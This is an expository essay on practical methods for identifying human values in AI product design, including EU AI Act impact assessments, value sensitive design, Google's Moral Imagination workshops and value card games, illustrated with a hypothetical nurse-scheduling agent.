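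The fundamental rights impact assessment in the European Union's AI Act is a good example. Under Article 27 of the Act, certain organisations have to carry out this assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
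- how people will oversee it;
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

A product manager can start on this list without a theory of fairness. For the nurse-scheduling agent, they would list patients among the affected groups. When describing the risks to nurses, they would probably mention lost sleep, childcare and the record of declined shifts. These answers concern welfare, autonomy and privacy, but the manager doesn't have to name any values to give them.

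Some evidence suggests that this format suits practitioners. Deng and colleagues describe an impact assessment template that researchers designed with AI developers and compliance specialists. Participants liked that it matched the AI Act's requirements and fitted into their existing development work. Rules that aren't laws can have a similar effect. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020) cites research on app developers in which a platform's approval process set off wider debates about privacy and ethics.

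But the duty to assess fundamental rights applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so a public hospital would probably have to assess an agent that chose nurses by how often they had said yes. The company that built the agent has other duties under the Act, but not this one. A private warehouse could use the same agent on its workers without making the assessment, although their sleep and childcare matter just as much.

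The Act originally set the starting date at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this type of high-risk system to December 2027 at the latest. An organisation should therefore check which date is in force.

When the law doesn't require anything for a system, people may conclude that there are no questions to ask about it. The lawyers Brenda Leong and Jey Kumarasamy report that clients have started asking why they need to do anything about a system that isn't legally "high risk". In *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance*, they consider this view of risk too narrow and unsafe for consumers. *Stronger Together* (2023) points out that transparency, for instance, goes beyond what the law strictly requires because it includes communicating well with people.

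Legal duties don't give staff expertise either. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people who knew how to do it. Law may even help keep reasoning about values unfamiliar, because staff who only answer lawyers' questions don't get to practise raising questions themselves.

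### Do staff lack skill or power?

These explanations lead to different predictions about training. If staff mainly lack skill, trained engineers should notice more ethical issues and act on more of them, even if their companies don't change. If staff mainly lack power, trained engineers should notice more issues but act no more often than untrained colleagues, and even experienced specialists should be unable to act on the issues they notice.

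The best evidence that skill matters comes from *Learning to prioritize the public good*, a survey of a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States. Engineers who remembered learning about their responsibilities to the public in engineering classes were more likely than others to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on something that concerned them, which suggests that training makes a difference. Training at work, in professional societies or in other parts of college had comparatively little effect. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had any such training.

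This is consistent with Cech's finding that students' concern for public welfare falls during an engineering degree. The usual curriculum may weaken that concern while classes that deal directly with public welfare strengthen students' understanding of it. But the survey relied on people's memories, and engineers who care about ethics may be more likely to choose such classes or to remember them. Engineers who took action also did not necessarily get a product changed.

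In a smaller study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022) gave 120 employed engineers an imaginary dilemma about a team designing a phone camera. In one version, a supervisor had falsified data about toxic materials. In another, the false data hid the camera's inability to recognise all skin tones. Engineers who reported relevant training as undergraduates were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work and less uncomfortable about reporting it. This is encouraging, but it is better evidence of willingness to speak up than of skill in finding values, because falsifying data is obviously wrong, while the difficulty in ordinary AI work is often that nothing looks wrong.

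The interviews by Varanasi and Goyal, and by Vlasceanu and colleagues, fit the prediction that people get stuck even when they see the problem. Cech and colleagues also cite a study in which nearly one in four professional engineers found it hard to balance professional ethics with their employer's demands.

A lack of power can't be the whole explanation, however. In the laboratory that Lee and colleagues observed, people didn't mention the test subjects, even though they talked freely with one another and with the professor in charge and didn't have to persuade a product manager first.

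Deng and colleagues also describe mistakes that more authority would not have prevented. Some practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from the data, which often fails because other information, such as part-time work, can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used selected ones to argue that the model was fair.

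It is also hard to choose between the two explanations using that review. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 mentioned a lack of organisational support, so at least 81 must have reported both. Only two of the 161 used controlled experiments, so there is very little evidence to separate the two causes. A good test would give some teams training, others more time and authority, and others both, and then compare what they built.

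For now, the most reasonable view is that staff overlook values because they lack the skill and habit of looking for them, and that the concerns they do have lead to no changes because they lack power. Each shortage probably makes the other worse, since someone whose concerns never change anything has little reason to practise finding them. Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly describe engineers as having learned to be passive about ethics. Their evidence comes from more than 70 workshops at Google, with voluntary participants and no formal measure of outcomes, so this remains a hypothesis.

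If it is right, training alone should help the scheduling team, but only to a limited extent. An engineer with better training might realise that stored reply times could count against nurses who are slow to answer, and suggest deleting the times after each shift. The product manager would still have to give her time to make the change, and the hospital's staffing office might prefer to keep the data.

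## How does value sensitive design find the values a system touches?

Value sensitive design gives staff a procedure for noticing values, so it addresses their lack of skill more than their lack of power. The team lists the people a system affects, works out how each group might gain or lose, and then asks which values those gains and losses involve. This way, the team doesn't have to rely on somebody happening to realise that, for example, stored reply times could hurt a nurse. Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods, and five of them are the main ones for finding values.

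### Conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

Value sensitive design divides the work into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, which is mostly desk work, the team lists stakeholders, benefits, harms and values, and writes a working definition of a few sentences for each important value. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, a 2019 paper on values in AI design, sums up the task as deciding "what values and whose values" the design should support.

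In an empirical investigation, the team uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to learn how the people concerned understand a value and how much they care about it compared with other things.

In a technical investigation, the team studies the technology itself. The team can work out which values each feature of an existing product helps or hinders, or design new features to support values it has already found.

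VSD prescribes no order for these investigations, because each one produces material for the others. Research on informed consent in web browsers is an example. Friedman and colleagues count people as informed if they have received and understood the relevant facts, and as consenting if they are competent to decide, free to refuse, and actually agree. Researchers used this definition to examine how browsers of the late 1990s handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, and found shortcomings. They then built an add-on for the Mozilla browser that let people manage cookies at the moment a site tried to set them.

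In related research, people drew what they thought a "secure connection" was. One drawing showed information encrypted on its way across the web, and another showed a protective box around a particular place on the web. A browser that reported a secure connection would have given these two people different ideas of what was safe, so disclosure alone would not have adequately informed them.

The same definition exposes a problem in the nurse-scheduling agent, which treats a nurse as having accepted a draft schedule if she doesn't object within 48 hours. A nurse who is on holiday and hasn't opened the app has neither understood the schedule nor agreed to it. The team can discover this problem by applying the definition, but it has to ask nurses whether they mind, and check the software to see whether the agent could wait for a reply. A request for confirmation would give nurses one more message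 to answer on a day off, so the team would need to talk to them again after changing the design.

### Stakeholders and the sources of values

The table sets out the five methods that do most of the finding.

| Method | What the team starts with | Typical questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder analysis | A description of the system and its setting | Who uses it? Who else gains or loses? | A list of groups, with reasons for including or omitting each |
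| Value source analysis | The project's commitments, the designers' own views and the stakeholder list | Who holds this value? Has the project agreed to serve it? | Separate lists of values, and the conflicts between them |
| Value scenario | A proposed feature and the stakeholder list | What happens if many people use this for years? | A short story that brings out side effects and values |
| Value-oriented interview | A feature or situation, and working definitions of values | Is this all right or not all right? Why? | Stakeholders' judgements and their reasons |
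| Value-oriented prototype | Several rough designs | Could you live with this one? What would you change? | Reactions to specific designs |

For stakeholder analysis, Friedman and colleagues recommend listing as many indirect groups as possible before narrowing the list. The team should give priority to groups that the system affects strongly, especially if there is a moral issue, and to large groups that it affects somewhat, and should record why it left the others out. A list of users would miss some of the people affected by one research project, which displayed a live view of an outdoor scene to people in windowless offices. The displays may have been good for the office workers, but the camera could intrude on the privacy and security of people walking past, particularly women.

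The scheduling team can find its indirect stakeholders by following what the agent produces. A roster determines who looks after the patients, a message at six in the morning may wake a nurse's family, and the penalty for agency costs reduces the work available to temporary nurses. The team might also list the ward's cleaners but then omit them, because a change in the nurses' shifts hardly affects their work. The Value Sensitive Design website recommends a toolkit called "stakeholder tokens" for identifying excluded groups and the relationships between groups.

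Some stakeholders can't speak freely. Friedman and colleagues warn that low-level employees often have little control over a system and need a way to contribute with as little risk as possible. A nurse may not want to criticise the agent in front of the head nurse who approves her shifts, so the team should interview the two separately. Young children and very ill patients may need an advocate.

Value source analysis then separates the values that the project has promised to serve from those of its designers and stakeholders. Suppose the software company has promised hospitals "safe staffing and fair rosters". The engineers personally value an elegant solution, the staffing office wants to control costs, and the nurses want to know their shifts in advance. When the team compares these values with the agent's four penalties, it finds that the penalty for an uneven spread of nights and weekends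 comes last. The company promised fair rosters, but the agent considers fairness only when rosters tie on the other three penalties. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the staffing office sets the order and never made the promise.

### Scenarios, interviews and prototypes

Software designers have long written short stories about a person using a product. A value scenario also includes people who don't use the product, and follows the effects of widespread use over a longer time. Researchers studying phone apps for monitoring teenagers wrote roughly 20 value scenarios before interviewing any families. In one, a father trusts his 14-year-old son, but a colleague tells him that any parent who doesn't use a tracking app is negligent. He secretly installs one and also learns things about his son's best friend. When the son finds out, he throws his phone away, and his relationship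 with his father never fully recovers. The story shows how tracking apps could change what people expect of a good parent, which would affect even parents who never wanted one.

Stakeholders can write scenarios too. Other researchers asked homeless young people for stories about how a mobile phone could keep someone safe. One young man said he would record police officers who harassed him. Another thought phones didn't keep people safe, because someone who called the police about a crime might get beaten up for it later. Both answers would have been useful to a designer who assumed that safety meant an emergency-call button.

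A scenario for the scheduling agent might be set two years after release, when every hospital in the region uses it. A nurse keeps her phone by the bed on her days off because a colleague's slow replies came up in an appraisal. Her seven-year-old son knows what the message tone means. When he needs medical tests, she gives this as her reason for requesting a day off, and the head nurse, who lives on the same street, reads it. The agency nurses who used to cover the ward have found other jobs, so nobody is left to call during a winter flu outbreak.

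This story brings in the son's privacy and the agency nurses' livelihoods, which a discussion of the app's features could easily miss. But people who have never worked on a ward made it up, so the team needs interviews to find out which of these worries nurses share and what else worries them.

Value-oriented interviews usually begin with a concrete feature. Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people have ideas about a value that they can't easily put into words. An interviewer learns more by asking whether a feature is all right or not all right, and then asking why more than once. In their hypothetical example, an older woman objects to a video system that lets her family check on her. She doesn't mind them knowing that she has visitors, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says that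 she might have a new friend and that it's none of her family's business. Her first answer shows that she values both her family's peace of mind and some control over what they see, and her second shows more precisely what privacy means to her.

An interviewer on the ward could ask a nurse whether it is all right for the agent to keep her reasons for requesting time off. If she says yes, the interviewer can vary the details by asking whether it would still be all right if the staffing office could read them, or if the agent kept them for five years. Researchers used this technique to ask how comfortable people were with searching public records by state, city, neighbourhood, home address or name. Varying the details shows where a person's judgement changes, which is much more useful to an engineer than a general statement that privacy matters.

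The interviewer can also tell a nurse that some nurses like getting the first call because they want the overtime, while others want the agent to share the calls evenly, and then ask which view is closer to her own. This gives her permission to disagree with the designers.

Researchers then use a coding manual to identify the values in the interview answers. The manual defines each category and gives up to three sample answers for it. The manual for interviews about cameras in a public plaza was 36 pages long. Few product teams will write anything that long, but even a one-page version lets a second reader check whether an answer concerns privacy.

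Prototypes help when people can't easily imagine a design. Researchers working on the security of implanted heart devices showed patients physical mock-ups, including a bracelet with a password on it, a tattoo of the password as a barcode, and the same tattoo in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. They made the mock-ups rough so that the designs would seem open to change. The patients objected to some of the approaches. All were meant to solve the same security problem, but a patient who has to wear a tattoo may care about more than security.

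The scheduling team could make three paper versions of the message the agent sends when somebody calls in sick. The first says only that the ward is short of a nurse. The second adds how many colleagues the agent has already asked. The third has a button that stops all messages until the next shift. A nurse might like the extra information in the second version, or might feel pressured by it. If she feels pressured, the team has found a threat to autonomy in a feature it probably added for transparency.

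### The values behind the scheduling agent

Once the team has listed the benefits and harms, it can match each one to a value. The table shows these matches for five groups. The nurses and managers use the agent, and the other groups are indirect stakeholders.

| Stakeholders | Likely benefits, and the values behind them | Likely harms, and the values behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | They can request time off at any hour (autonomy). They can see how the agent has shared out nights and weekends (fairness). | Managers can read their private reasons for requests (privacy). Messages interrupt their days off (calmness, welfare). Silence counts as agreement (informed consent). |
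| Managers | They spend less time drawing up rosters (welfare). They can check how the agent filled a gap (accountability). | The head nurse answers for schedules that she approved but couldn't fully check (accountability). She may feel unable to overrule the agent (autonomy). |
| Patients | Fewer shifts are short of nurses (safety). | A nurse who has come in on her day off may be tired (safety). They may see a different nurse every day (trust). |
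| Nurses' children | The family can plan around a four-week roster (family life). | A parent leaves at short notice (family life). A child's illness appears in the agent's log (privacy). |
| Agency staff | The ward can book them earlier when a draft roster shows a gap (financial security). | They lose shifts because the agent tries to avoid their cost (financial security). They can't make requests or object to a roster (fairness). |

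Until the team talks to these groups, the table contains only informed guesses. Some entries also depend on software details that the team can check. For example, nurses can see how the agent divided nights and weekends only if the app shows them their colleagues' shifts, which some colleagues may not want.

Friedman and Kahn's list of values does not include family life or financial security. A team could file both under human welfare, but that would make it harder to see that the agent trades one group's income against another group's time at home. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that a list is always incomplete and can make the listed values seem more important than others, but it also gives a team a quick start and helps to justify the work to sceptical colleagues.

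### What AI makes harder

VSD began with technologies whose limits were fairly clear, but with AI it can be difficult to say what the system is. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, a German research institute, points out that AI systems range from a single model to a complex arrangement of technology and people, which makes it hard to identify the stakeholders and their values. Suppose the scheduling company uses another firm's language model to read the nurses' requests. A child's diagnosis may then pass through that firm's computers. The team will miss this if it counts only its own code as the system, but if it includes everything that went into the language model, it will have to consider millions of people whose writing the other firm used for training.

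An AI system's behavior may also change after its release. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that wants software to pick out suspicious returns. To avoid bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and postal codes, which can reveal it. The software may still be biased if its training examples are unrepresentative or if it learns from prejudiced officials. Even without these problems, it may become biased as it continues to learn, and the designers may be unable to detect this by inspecting the network. Umbrello and van de Poel say that a system can in this way "disembody" the values its designers built into it.

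The scheduling agent could change even if it never learned from its own decisions. Its supplier might replace the language model with a newer version that treats politely worded requests as less urgent. Nurses who write politely, or who are less confident in the language, would then have fewer requests granted, even though the scheduling team hadn't changed its own code. The team couldn't learn about this from interviews held before the release. The nurses' values may also change, for example if they come to accept messages on days off as normal.

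VSD is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. A team can begin with a value, a technology or a setting, but stakeholder analysis sooner or later requires a setting, and a company that trains a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether its customers will use it for rosters, school essays or legal letters. Umbrello notes in *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design* that a single organisation can design an AI system that then spreads around the world. The most workable answer is probably for the model's developer to examine effects that recur in most settings, such as what happens to stored conversations, while a company that uses the model for hospital rosters examines the ward. This works only if the developer tells the company enough about the model and neither assumes that the other has done the whole job.

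### Proposed changes to the method

Umbrello and van de Poel respond by adding values, principles and a longer timescale to VSD. They say a design should promote values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health, and must respect those from a European Union expert group: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people should be able to understand how the system works, and somebody should be accountable for it). The team adds whatever it learns from stakeholders in the particular setting.

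In the design, promoted values become targets that the system should meet as far as possible, while respected values become limits that it may not cross. The scheduling agent already works this way, since it minimises staff shortages but may never break the rules on rest periods. Nobody has yet made the nurses' privacy a limit.

To help teams turn values into requirements, Umbrello and van de Poel add seven principles from research on AI for social good. One is to release a system in small steps and test it at each step. They also extend VSD to the system's whole life, so the team monitors it after release and redesigns it if it begins to affect values in unexpected ways. This is their most useful proposal for AI because it deals directly with changes in a system's behaviour.

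Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate the process with Corona Datenspende, an app through which people in Germany could donate health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. The app was voluntary, but they point out that an employer or a public transport company might require people to use it. Such an app might also give people a false sense of security and lead them to keep less distance from others. A team could protect privacy to some extent through technical choices such as deleting data automatically, but it would have to test the app on a small scale to learn how people behave with it.

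They applied the method to an app that already existed, so the example doesn't test the method. They also call the app a contact-tracing app, but it mapped possible infections by postal code, so some of the risks they discuss apply to other apps instead. The process begins with an analysis of the context, so it doesn't solve the problem of general-purpose models.

Responsible AI toolkits are collections of guides, worksheets or software that help teams examine the ethics of their products. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024) argues that VSD suits these toolkits because teams can add it to their existing design processes and it encourages practitioners to reflect on their own part in the result. Few toolkits explicitly focus on VSD so far. For a team with little time, using one that does may be a more realistic way to start with VSD than running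 a separate research programme.

The guide that CAIS announced keeps the original method and is meant to make its steps clearer. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, recommend starting with a conceptual investigation, then doing empirical and technical work, and repeating all three. Before starting, researchers should examine and record their own values, since these influence which questions they ask. They should identify stakeholders with an established procedure, such as a structured workshop. After turning values into design recommendations, they should check the result against similar systems or show mock-ups to other people.

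Cociancig and Heuer outline how value sensitive design would work for a psychotherapy chatbot. The research team would hold a workshop to identify stakeholders and interview users about their values. It would then ask another group, such as psychotherapists, about features like data storage and the chatbot's emotional responses. Finally, it would build a prototype, compare it with an existing chatbot and revise it. Cociancig and Heuer have not carried out this plan, so it shows how the steps fit together but not how well they work.

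### How completely researchers apply VSD

Published projects often leave out parts of the method. *Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann, 2018) examined 219 papers from 1996 to 2016. Only 17 developed a technology using all three investigations. Another 106 used none of the three, 63 only discussed what particular values mean, and 33 proposed individual techniques or extensions of VSD.

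Even those 17 projects had gaps:

- 3 named a specific or reproducible method for identifying stakeholders;
- 9 explicitly mentioned identifying benefits and harms;
- 11 described their empirical methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- 4 reported going back and forth between the investigations.

The figure for stakeholders is the most worrying for anyone who wants to find values, because a team that misses a group will probably miss that group's values too. It also leaves product teams with very few examples to copy. Seven projects recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method, called value dams and flows, to deal with this.

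Gerdes and Frandsen asked in the title of their 2023 review what had happened to the technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer cite the review as evidence that VSD research often neglects these investigations. This is a serious omission for engineers, who need to know which part of a system affects a value before they can change that part.

Studies of AI appear to do better. Cociancig and Heuer found 37 that applied VSD to AI, of which 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds. They later describe those 21 as "almost all" of the studies, which is an overstatement. It is also unclear whether practice has improved since Winkler and Spiekermann's earlier review, because that review counted only projects that developed a technology, while Cociancig and Heuer included more theoretical work and excluded 155 publications with no VSD investigation.

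Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating a design phase, although several described improving a prototype after feedback. Some teams may have repeated steps without mentioning it. A system that changes after release needs repeated investigation more than most, but these studies offer little guidance on how to do it.

The technical work was often vague too. Many researchers said they had translated values into design requirements but didn't explain how. Just one study mentioned generative AI, and researchers used much the same procedure for chatbots, drones and recommender systems. This uniformity may partly reflect Cociancig and Heuer's decision to exclude studies that modified VSD. Value-sensitive algorithm design, which was outside their sample, adapts VSD to the choice of algorithm.

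Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability, although all three are on VSD's own list. This could mean that usability matters less in AI, but it could equally reflect what researchers expected to find. Sadek and colleagues have criticised VSD projects for applying ready-made lists instead of asking stakeholders. Cociancig and Heuer report no general preference for either approach in AI research, but in their results most values came more often from the literature or the researchers than from stakeholders.

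All these reviews cover academic publications, so they reveal little about companies. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* examined whether VSD was part of the design methodologies that people use in practice. It found only limited use, with some recent attempts to increase it.

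## How does a value exercise run inside a team?

In a value exercise, a team works through prepared questions, stories or cards about its own product. This takes an hour or a day, which many product teams could spare even though few have time for the interviews, prototypes and repeated investigations of a full VSD project. Usually only the team takes part, sometimes with a facilitator, so the exercise can't replace interviews with the people affected.

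The best documented example is Google's Moral Imagination workshop. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) defines moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views that reveal new considerations or approaches.

### From intake to responsibility objectives

Taking part is voluntary, and a team lead, product manager or other team member asks for the workshop. The facilitators first hold a scoping discussion with whoever asked to find out what the team is building, why it wants the workshop and how its members get on, and to agree on goals. They also collect details for a story they will write about the team's own technology. The workshop takes one or two days. Lange and colleagues (2023) say it typically suits teams at an early stage, when plans can still change.

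Participants begin by naming the values that already guide their work. They discuss their personal motives, the good they expect the technology to do, and what the world would be like if everybody used it. The facilitators then explain what a value is, and the groups negotiate which values matter most and what each one means for this product. They then compare the resulting list with their current plans. The nurse-scheduling team might write down "giving nurses their time back" and then realise that its agent messages nurses on their days off.

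Next, the facilitators challenge this picture with a technomoral scenario, a short story set five or ten years ahead, when the ethical effects of the team's technology have become visible. The story ends on a cliffhanger. VSD's value scenarios are similar, but here the participants also act out the conflict.

Keeling and colleagues have published a complete scenario about an invented technology. In 2034 a Dublin company called Intentional Rain, working with the United Nations, learns to steer rain clouds towards a country in drought. Six weeks after the launch, heavy rain has washed away topsoil in that country, an area to the southeast is getting much less rain, and farmers in neighbouring Beeland report that their honeybees are disappearing. The company doesn't know why, and Beeland's president declares that Beeland never consented.

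A facilitator reads the story aloud without passing judgement. Participants then choose roles: Beeland's farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or the UN spokesperson. Each group prepares an opening statement and questions for the others, and they all meet in a mock public hearing. Afterwards they discuss what mattered most to each party, where the parties' interests conflicted, and what each party ought to do now. The facilitators' notes include points the group may have missed, such as that the people whose weather changed had no say in the project, and that the company could have started on a small scale and watched for side effects.

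For the scheduling team, the facilitators might write a story about a patient who dies on a ward where three of the five nurses had come in on their day off. The agent had picked those three because they usually replied fastest. The story ends when the health ministry calls a hearing. One engineer would have to speak as the patient's son, another as an agency nurse who used to cover such shifts, and a third would defend the agent's order of penalties in public.

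Teams then do two more exercises. In one, they consider what might go wrong for different stakeholders by using a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people judge an arrangement without knowing their own position in it. In the other, they go through a list of types of harm, write down how their product could cause each one, and look for other ways to build it. By now the team should have a list of people whose views it lacks and a list of possible harms.

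Participants then deliberate about value tensions, cases in which serving one value, or one group's values, makes it harder to serve another. The facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what responsibilities the team has, and what it is still unsure about. They briefly introduce moral theories to help participants look at a problem from several angles. Participants respond to arguments from different points of view and try to agree on how to resolve a particular tension. The scheduling team could discuss whether the agent should share its requests evenly among the nurses or first ask the nurse most likely to say yes, which fills the gap quickly and protects patients.

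In the last step, the team writes specific responsibility objectives into its ordinary planning documents. At Google, those documents are usually a product requirements document or the team's "objectives and key results", a list of goals with measures of success. Each objective commits the team to an investigation, a design change or a review. For example, a team could write "By the end of March, the designer interviews eight nurses about messages on days off, and the product manager decides whether to add quiet hours" rather than "Respect nurses' free time", which would be too vague.

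After the workshop, the facilitators discuss among themselves what worked. Where possible, they later ask the team whether it has acted on its objectives.

### Why some workshops fail

Lange and colleagues (2026) analysed what had gone wrong in more than 70 of these workshops, held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 participants, or roughly 14 per workshop. They closely examined the notes, worksheets and debriefs from a varied selection of workshops, then checked whether the same patterns appeared in the others. Lange also observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants.

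Their explanation centres on epistemic trust, the degree to which staff find an exercise, its facilitators and its content credible enough to take seriously. If trust is low, participants hold back and the discussion produces little. The table lists the five dimensions of epistemic trust, with a typical failure and a remedy for each.

| Dimension | What participants need to believe | A typical failure | What facilitators can do |
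|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The exercise is about their own work | The scenario is generic, or so far in the future that nobody recognises the product | Learn about the project beforehand and rewrite the scenario |
| Inclusivity | They can safely disagree | Senior staff dominate and junior staff defer to them | Collect written answers before anyone speaks |
| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to answer | Participants say that "legal would need to weigh in" | Ask what the team itself can decide |
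| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator gets a technical fact wrong | Admit the mistake and let a more technical colleague step in |
| Alignment | The exercise helps them do their job well | The team's insights never reach its project documents | Turn them into responsibility objectives |

Lange and colleagues describe 24 failure modes. According to their interviews, a workshop's success depended most on how well the scenario fit the team's project. That fit is hard to get right because a story set far in the future can reveal social changes that nobody on the team has considered, but has less to do with the decisions the team has to make next week.

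Teams that worked well together sometimes had shallower discussions because disagreeing was socially risky. But the teams whose members felt most comfortable expressing their views developed the most elaborate ethical frameworks. A team can evidently get on well without its members feeling free to disagree, so a facilitator who sees quick agreement should ask for objections.

Some of the remedies can cause problems. Calling on quiet participants sometimes produced only reluctant, minimal answers. Facilitators who know the technology well gain credibility but may accept the engineers' view of the problem too readily. The most serious difficulty comes from presenting ethics as good for the product. The scheduling team would probably welcome the argument that rested nurses are less likely to resign, but if the hospital's figures later showed no effect on resignations, the team would have lost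 its only agreed reason for letting nurses rest.

Teams close to a major launch tended to postpone the workshop unless a member pointed out the possible consequences of an ethical failure. Lange and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 participants, because people in groups of 20 or more often took part less fully and made more superficial commitments.

In one of five anonymised cases, a senior manager took over the conversation early and used the project's ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made. During the time set aside for individual reflection, he posted his own thoughts in the shared chat. The junior engineers said very little. The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everybody wrote an answer before speaking, invited junior members to speak by name, and gently redirected the manager when he spoke for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising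 concerns that challenged what he had said. Calling on people may have worked here because they had already written down their answers.

In another case, a company restructuring changed a project shortly after the workshop, and the team eventually shelved its responsibility objectives. But the team had also made a company-wide presentation, which interested neighbouring teams, and an internal website, which people continued to use to discuss the ethics of that product area.

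Lange and colleagues derive nine principles from the failures:

- fit the content to the team's project;
- present the workshop as a shared inquiry, not a correction;
- use facilitators who between them know both ethics and the technology;
- give everyone a structured chance to speak, and invite dissent;
- leave the reasoning and the responsibility with the team;
- challenge assumptions without attacking people;
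- agree openly on the goals before starting;
- put the results into documents the team already uses;
- explain why the workshop includes role-play.

These principles are sensible, and a company could adopt most of them at little cost, though finding facilitators who can talk to engineers about both ethics and system architecture is probably expensive. Lange and colleagues haven't tested whether any of the principles prevents the failure it addresses.

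### What the follow-up found

Lange and colleagues' most useful finding for other companies is that when teams put responsibility objectives into their requirements documents or quarterly goals, they showed signs of still paying attention to those objectives in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in a general discussion typically had little visible effect afterward.

This is plausible, since teams return to their planning documents regularly and rarely reread workshop notes. But the facilitators did not collect follow-up information systematically, and teams that were keener from the start may have been more willing to write objectives down. Teams may also have kept up the discussion without changing the product. The restructured project is a partial exception, because its presentation and website outlasted its formal objectives.

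Writing concerns as objectives can also narrow them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that teams may reduce ethical commitments to tasks that fit their existing priorities. For example, an objective to interview eight nurses fits into a quarterly plan more easily than the question of whether the agent should contact nurses on their days off at all. However, the workshop is also meant to let teams question a project's aims.

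All the teams volunteered, so the findings don't apply to compulsory workshops or to teams that would never have signed up. If these failures happened among willing teams, they are probably at least as common elsewhere. The study covered only one company and had no comparison group or formal measure of outcomes. The researchers also had an interest in the workshop's success. All seven worked for Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research, and three still do and own shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. They disclose this and report their own failures in detail, which suggests they weren't trying to promote the workshop. Even so, their account is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much good the workshops do.

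### Cards that ask questions, and cards that assign roles

A company without trained facilitators can buy or print a deck of cards to run a value exercise. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known deck, the Envisioning Cards, which grew out of value sensitive design. A team uses the cards to consider who the stakeholders are, what happens over time, which values are involved, and what happens when use becomes pervasive. The cards are general enough to use for almost any technology, so they don't help a team work out what a particular AI capability might do to people.

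*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents Microsoft's game Judgment Call as a combination of value sensitive design and design fiction, which uses invented stories and objects to explore possible technologies. According to UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, the team first chooses a real or fictional product and lists its direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. Each player then draws cards that specify a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, and writes a product review to match. Finally, the players share and discuss their reviews.

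For the scheduling agent, a player might draw "agency nurse", "fairness" and one star. The review could read: "I covered this ward for six years. Now the software calls me only when everyone else has said no." Another player might draw five stars for the same nurse and have to think of something she gains, such as earlier notice of a gap in the schedule. Because the cards assign the opinion, an engineer can criticise the product without seeming disloyal.

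IoF2020's *Game Rules* describes a similar game in which players shuffle the reviews before reading them out, which probably makes it harder to tell who wrote each one. It recommends a group that includes sales, finance and human resources staff as well as engineers. Everybody needs to know enough about how the product will work.

The game's main weakness is that the players invent the stakeholders' opinions. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* says the game isn't meant to replace thorough user research. The principle cards also come from a fixed list of Microsoft's AI principles: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability. Like Friedman and Kahn's list of values, this list leaves out family life. It also omits autonomy.

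Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and one activist team play an AI ethics game. They draw on research suggesting that checklists and toolkits can make concerns outside their scope seem illegitimate. The cards in a deck could therefore affect which concerns seem legitimate, as well as which topics players choose. Adding a blank card to each deck, for a value that the players name themselves, would be a simple precaution.

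### Value Cards for choosing between models

*Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a deck that connects values to the numbers engineers use to judge a model. The example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Eight model cards show how eight versions of the software perform, four persona cards describe people with different priorities, and three checklist cards contain questions about societal values, stakeholders and impacts.

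One model card shows why people might disagree. The model it describes predicts correctly for 70.4% of defendants. Among those who don't reoffend, it wrongly flags 5.7% of White defendants and 15.1% of African American defendants. It misses 65.2% of those who do reoffend. The persona cards give each group one main concern. Judges want accuracy, defendants want fewer false alarms, community members want the model to miss fewer reoffenders, and fairness advocates want smaller differences between racial groups. No model is best for everyone, so the players have to negotiate.

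Shen and colleagues tried the cards in an online class at Carnegie Mellon University with 62 students, 56 of whom allowed the use of their data. The students worked in 14 teams. All had the model cards, and some also had personas, checklists or both. Average scores on a quiz about the performance measures rose from 68% before the exercise to 84% a week after it. The average number of measures that students chose as mattering most when tuning an algorithm rose from 2.3 to 2.8. Ten teams agreed on a model to recommend, and the other four explained why they couldn't.

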